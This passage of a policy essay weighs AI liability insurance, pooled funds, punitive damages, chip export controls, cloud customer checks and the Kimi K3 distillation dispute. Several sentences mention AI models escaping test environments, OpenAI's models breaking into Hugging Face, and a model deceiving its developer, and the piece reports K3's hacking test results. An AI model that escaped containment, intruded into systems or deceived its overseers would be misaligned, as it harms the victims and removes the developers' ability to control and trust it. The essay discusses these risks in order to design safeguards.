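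Insurance works only if the insurer can check the developer's precautions and estimate the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes and little information about new methods. They would probably charge an unfamiliar developer more, or refuse to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell to new developers, it would effectively ban them from the market.

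Legislators would also have to decide who must buy insurance and how much. Ordinary liability avoids this question because it applies only after someone is harmed, whereas insurance has to be bought beforehand. If the duty to insure covered only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a company that trained a model with less computation, such as R1, would not have to buy any. Weil suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would match the risk better, but it depends on the same tests that a licensing agency would need.

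### Pooled funds on the nuclear model

Nuclear power presents a similar problem, because a rare accident could cost more than the operator has. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each US reactor site to have private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount, and if damages exceed it, Congress decides whether to provide more.

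A shared fund also gives companies a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators founded an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. An AI fund might encourage OpenAI and Google to look closely at a new member, since they would have to pay for its mistakes. They might also use safety as an excuse to keep a competitor out, so an independent body should decide who can join.

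The nuclear arrangement would be difficult to copy. Only ten developers had matched GPT-5 by August 2026, and four of them were Chinese. If the other six had to provide $16 billion between them, each would owe about $2.7 billion after an accident. Google could pay that much, but a start-up might go bankrupt when asked to pay. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this. A levy on computing, for example, would make a new company contribute as soon as it began training, long before it had any revenue. It would collect little from a developer whose method needs little computing.

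### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main idea is to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a disaster bankrupts them and leaves courts unable to collect damages. Smaller accidents sometimes reveal that a company was risking such a disaster. When one does, Weil would let the court award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, even if nobody at the company was malicious or reckless.

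Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. The release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident that costs $5 million. To make the developer bear the full $100 million in expectation, the punitive award after the smaller accident would have to be

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion.

A start-up with $100 million couldn't pay this, but the threat would still affect it. Its expected payment for the catastrophe itself is only 0.0001 × $100 million, or $10,000. With Weil's punitive damages, it has a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $10 million. That is only a tenth of the expected harm, but a far stronger incentive than $10,000.

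The proposal helps only with disasters that smaller accidents tend to warn of. A developer's models might repeatedly break out of test environments before one of them does serious damage, and the Hugging Face attack could be a warning of that kind. But a terrorist's first successful use of a model to build a weapon might cause a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it.

Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen. Experts for the two sides could easily give estimates that differ a thousandfold, and the award would differ as much. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation for the accident. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. Ten years earlier it had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's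 scheme could have caused much more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the case. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by creating a civil penalty, paid to the state, for dangerous near misses.

### Liability protection in exchange for private oversight

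Dean Ball, who proposed the $1 billion research threshold with Ketan Ramakrishnan, would offer developers liability protection in exchange for meeting safety standards. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that government license private bodies to set the standards and certify developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. The government could revoke the licence of a private body that did its job badly. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble these bodies, but very large developers would have to hire one and would get no comparable protection.

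Ball's case rests on the weaknesses of lawsuits as a way of making rules. A judge or jury without technical training decides what a developer should have done, often years after the harm, and different courts can reach different answers. A specialised body could set standards beforehand. Developers would then know what they had to do, which might help a new company more than a competitor with hundreds of lawyers.

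The protection mainly hurts victims. If a certified developer's model helps a criminal hurt people, the victims can sue the criminal, who is probably poor or in hiding, but not the developer. The developer also loses its financial reason to take any precaution that the private body doesn't require. The protection wouldn't necessarily apply when a model does harm that no customer asked for, so Hugging Face might still be able to sue.

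The bargain also appeals least to the developers that liability deters least. Suppose certification costs $2 million and a company's models carry $10 million in expected harm from misuse. A rich company would save $10 million in expected damages, so it would join. The start-up with $100 million would save only $1 million, because it could never have paid the rest, so it would stay out. It might still join if customers or investors insisted on certification, or if a subsidy brought the price below $1 million. Compulsory membership would cover the start-up, but the law would then need a threshold for who must join.

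## Rules on chips, cloud services and shared defences

A developer that is too small, spends too little or is too distant to be covered by the laws above still needs computers. Rules on chips and cloud services place duties on the supplier, so legislators don't have to guess which developer will lead. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a hard test for these rules. It came close to the best American models on some benchmarks, and within a week the White House had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips. Anyone can now download K3, so any further protection has to come from defences that work against every model.

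### Customer checks by cloud providers

Banks have to find out who their customers are, and several proposals would apply the same idea to companies that rent out computers.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. When a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. American and foreign customers would have faced the same checks.

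In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed national rules for cloud services that covered foreign customers only. American providers would have had to verify each foreign customer's identity and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report within 15 days if a foreigner was training a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

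The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, covers models, chips and cloud services in one bill. Mitt Romney was the main sponsor, joined by four other senators.

| Who has the duty | What the bill would have required |
|---|---|
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations that people in the US can use | Test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and notify a new federal office before release |
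| Owners of data centres with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Report the location and the owner's name |
| Sellers of advanced chips, and cloud providers | Check foreign customers, and report those that could threaten national security |

The customer checks would have covered the buyer's name, ultimate owners and internet address, and where it would use the product. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review a model and could have prohibited its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

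The checks on foreign customers had no minimum size, so they would have covered a foreign company whose training method was efficient enough to stay under the 10^26 threshold. The bill also defined advanced chips using the Commerce Department's export list, which officials can update. But the Secretary of Commerce could only have recommended a new definition of a covered model to Congress.

However, the Senate bill counted any company organised under American law as a US person, so a foreign developer could have rented computers through an American subsidiary without being checked, and an American start-up would have escaped the checks too. SB 1047 would have handled both cases better, but only above its compute threshold. A better law would require checks on all customers who rent more than a modest amount of computing, wherever they are based.

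A customer could still split its rental among several providers, and none of them would know the total. Only the report from the data-centre owner would help with developers that train on their own hardware, such as Google.

### Export controls and location checks

American export controls on chips use a performance threshold, so they apply to Nvidia, its competitor AMD and any company that overtakes them. The main measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for China. Nvidia's GB300 systems use chips that perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each scores at least

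2,500 × 16 = 40,000,

more than eight times the threshold.

Officials can still make exceptions. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its older H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, although that chip also scores far above 4,800. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a May 2026 memo reaffirmed the ban on selling the newer Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, to Chinese companies.

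Smugglers have found ways around the licence. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, partly by relabelling them with the name of a fake company. In April that year a US House committee on competition with China had asked Nvidia for details of its sales in Asia, after concluding that restricted chips had probably reached DeepSeek. Nvidia said it followed the government's export rules.

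A location check would make smuggling harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill from 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying where they are. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

(round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

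If a chip answers a server in Bangkok within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply is ambiguous, since the network may just be busy. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer in Beijing can rent one that never leaves Thailand. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to such rentals.

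### What Kimi K3 can do

Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). It published them on time. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them at a time, according to the *Kimi K3* model card.

K3 was near the frontier on general work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares it with other models at release on two tests of professional tasks. K3 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one and came second to Claude Fable 5 on the other. Three months earlier, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier.

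K3 was much weaker at hacking. The next table shows results from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, alongside an average that The Decoder reported for the leading American models.

| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known browser flaws into attacks | 76% | 32% |
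| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 28.5 | Step 17 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 7 and 6, for the best two | 1 |

The single complete attack matters because it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small, had no active defenders and was built with a way in, so the result doesn't mean K3 could break into a well-run bank. But K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

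Stronger safeguards would have helped only partly, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around them, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Running K3 requires powerful equipment, since its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. But they would fit in the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which has about 2.3 terabytes, and a criminal group with money could rent one.

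Most users will probably rely on a hosting company instead. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering the model on the day Moonshot released the weights. Interconnected considers the threshold low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models.

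The licence protects Moonshot's income and does nothing for safety, but governments could also regulate the hosting companies. A law could require these companies to watch for customers who use any model for hacking, whether it came from Moonshot or Meta. The law would cover a new leader's open-weight model from the first day, but not private copies.

### The White House accusation and the replies

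On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build K3. He also wrote that the company had obtained servers with GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He alleged that Moonshot had switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Despite its title, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* reports only the accusation, and notes that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) also attributes the claims about purchased servers and rented foreign computers to the US government.

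*Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) pointed out that Kratsios did not present evidence that K3 contained anything learned from Fable. Kratsios also said only that Moonshot "likely" used the Thai chips for K3, so it may not have used them.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. He joked that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other AI experts called the accusation political or reckless and said that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

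China's Commerce Ministry also cited the short interval between the releases and said the US had no evidence. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary, notes that the ministry denied the distillation but argued that the practice is common among companies in both countries.

The timing argument is good against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but weaker if Moonshot only used Fable to improve a nearly finished model. Fable had also been public from 9 to 12 June, before the Commerce Department's restrictions. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

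Training on another model's answers can be very quick. Anthropic had earlier alleged that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, recounts. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model of K3's size on them would take about

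6 × (104 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations.

About 3,200 GB300 chips could do this in under two hours. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the text would cost $1.6 million. Collecting the text without getting caught would probably take much longer than training on it. Fifteen days might therefore have been enough, but this doesn't show that Moonshot did it. The earlier allegation also concerned models older than Fable.

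### What these rules would have caught

Even if every part of the accusation is true, K3 may have needed surprisingly few chips. By the usual formula, a model with 104 billion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If Moonshot used 40 trillion, the initial training would take about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which 3,200 GB300 chips could perform in 90 days at 40% of full speed. Reinforcement learning would add to this.

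Such a cluster has 8% of the capacity at which S. 5616 required a data-centre report. It also uses well under 1% of the number of chips Nvidia sells in a year, so a control could stop almost all smuggling and still let through enough chips for a model like K3. The next table assumes that the accusation is accurate.

| Rule | Likely result for K3 |
|---|---|
| Export licence for chips | Makes selling the servers to Moonshot illegal, but doesn't locate them |
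| Location check | Could expose servers smuggled into China, but not rented ones in Thailand |
| Report from data-centre owners | Misses a cluster of this size |
| Check on cloud customers | Could identify Moonshot, if the Thai provider looked behind the customer's name |
| Check on customers of American AI models | Could uncover the distillation, if the developer linked the accounts |

More efficient training further weakens the chip rules. Moonshot says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. If so, the company needs only about 40% as many chips as before for the same result.

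The supplier in the last row of the table is the developer that sells access to its model. Stout argues that the developer can best prevent distillation because it can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use long before an official could. He would leave open-weight models alone and abandon chip controls, which he thinks encourage Chinese companies to replace American suppliers. His case for monitoring access is stronger than his case against chip controls, because even controls that some buyers evade make chips more expensive and harder to get, and he accepts that the controls may buy time.

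Monitoring is difficult too, because the developer has to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking customers are working together. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, about what a busy programmer might send. The Atlantic Council compares the problem with the spyware trade, in which sellers set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export rules. It cites reports that OpenAI and Google supplied Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and recommends ownership checks on resellers and business customers throughout the market instead of restrictions on one company at a time.

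Politics can also delay restrictions on named companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

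### American companies that use Chinese models

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading K3, because the list restricts what American companies send to Moonshot. Stout adds that trying to ban the file under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which helped block restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

By then, many American companies depended on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for simpler work. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable's price. Thinking Machines, one of the American developers that matched GPT-5, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. American and Chinese developers therefore distil each other's models, although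 using a model whose licence allows it is different from using fraudulent accounts.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the worry in Washington about this wider adoption. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the US to build up its own open models.

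This kind of purchasing rule is easy to enforce, since the government can refuse to buy from a contractor that breaks it. It makes sense if the danger is hidden behaviour that a foreign developer put into the model. It wouldn't stop criminals from using K3, and it wouldn't cover an American open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities. Congress would also have to decide whether Cursor's agent counts as a Chinese model, the same problem the EU and California had with modified models.

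### Leaders in chips and cloud computing

Rules on suppliers rely on an assumption about which chip and cloud companies will lead, instead of one about which AI developers will. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in mid-2025, according to Synergy Research Group.

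Assuming that the main chip supplier will stay the same is probably safer than assuming that the leading developer will. First place on the Capabilities Index has changed hands eleven times since GPT-4, while Nvidia has dominated the market for training chips throughout. Factories and data centres take years to build, so regulators should have some warning of a new supplier. But if Huawei's chips became good enough for frontier training, an American licence would no longer give the US much influence over Chinese developers. Regulators would notice the change but couldn't do much about it.

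The big cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google develops frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and OpenAI. If they had to ask what a start-up planned to train, they could learn a competitor's strategy. A law should require them to send this information to the regulator and keep it from their own AI staff.

If a leading laboratory goes bankrupt, chip rules still apply to whoever buys its hardware, so a foreign buyer would need a licence. The rules don't cover the model's weights, which someone could copy onto a few disks.

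### Patching, DNA screening and incident reports

Even after a model like K3 is public, governments can make attacks less likely to succeed through defences that work regardless of the developer's nationality, budget or training method.

Faster patching is the most direct defence against hacking. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are already known, so a model that can exploit them mainly threatens people who haven't updated their software. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a newly published flaw into an attack. An organisation that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 25 days, but one that takes seven days is exposed for two.

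Governments already regulate how security flaws are handled. Since 2021, US federal agencies have had to fix most flaws on an official list of those being used by attackers, normally within two weeks if the flaw is recent. The EU has required manufacturers since September 2026 to report actively exploited flaws in their products within 24 hours, and from December 2027 they must also supply security updates. Neither rule mentions AI, and both apply whether the attacker uses K3, Fable or no AI.

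Patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that defenders haven't found. OpenAI's models used several such flaws when they broke into Hugging Face, so installing updates promptly would not have been enough.

DNA screening can also help prevent misuse of AI regardless of which developer built the model. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen usually has to order DNA from a company that makes it, and the company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In the US, screening has been largely voluntary. In a test that researchers at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A legal duty to screen would have to cover every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check.

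AI can also help people get around the screening. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The remaining 3% is a reason to check customers as well as sequences. Small machines that make DNA need their own controls, since their owners don't have to order DNA from a supplier.

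Public incident reporting would help the defenders see what to prepare for. Developers must already report incidents under the state laws, but a public system can also accept reports from victims and researchers, who may be the only ones to notice harm from an open-weight model. Aviation has had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers.

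An AI incident database needs to keep allegations separate from confirmed events. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary stating that Moonshot's alleged actions "constitute intellectual property theft". The OECD warns that the monitor doesn't give its official views, but someone counting entries would still count this one as a theft. Labelling each entry "alleged", "disputed" or "confirmed" would fix most of the problem, if someone kept the labels up to date.

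None of these defences works inside a laboratory. Patches don't stop an employee from stealing a model's weights, and a DNA supplier can't tell that an unreleased model has started deceiving its developer. If a company uses its best model only to design the next one, outsiders may have no incident to report until something escapes. Only someone with access to the laboratory could find these problems earlier, and a law requiring that access has to say which laboratories must give it.
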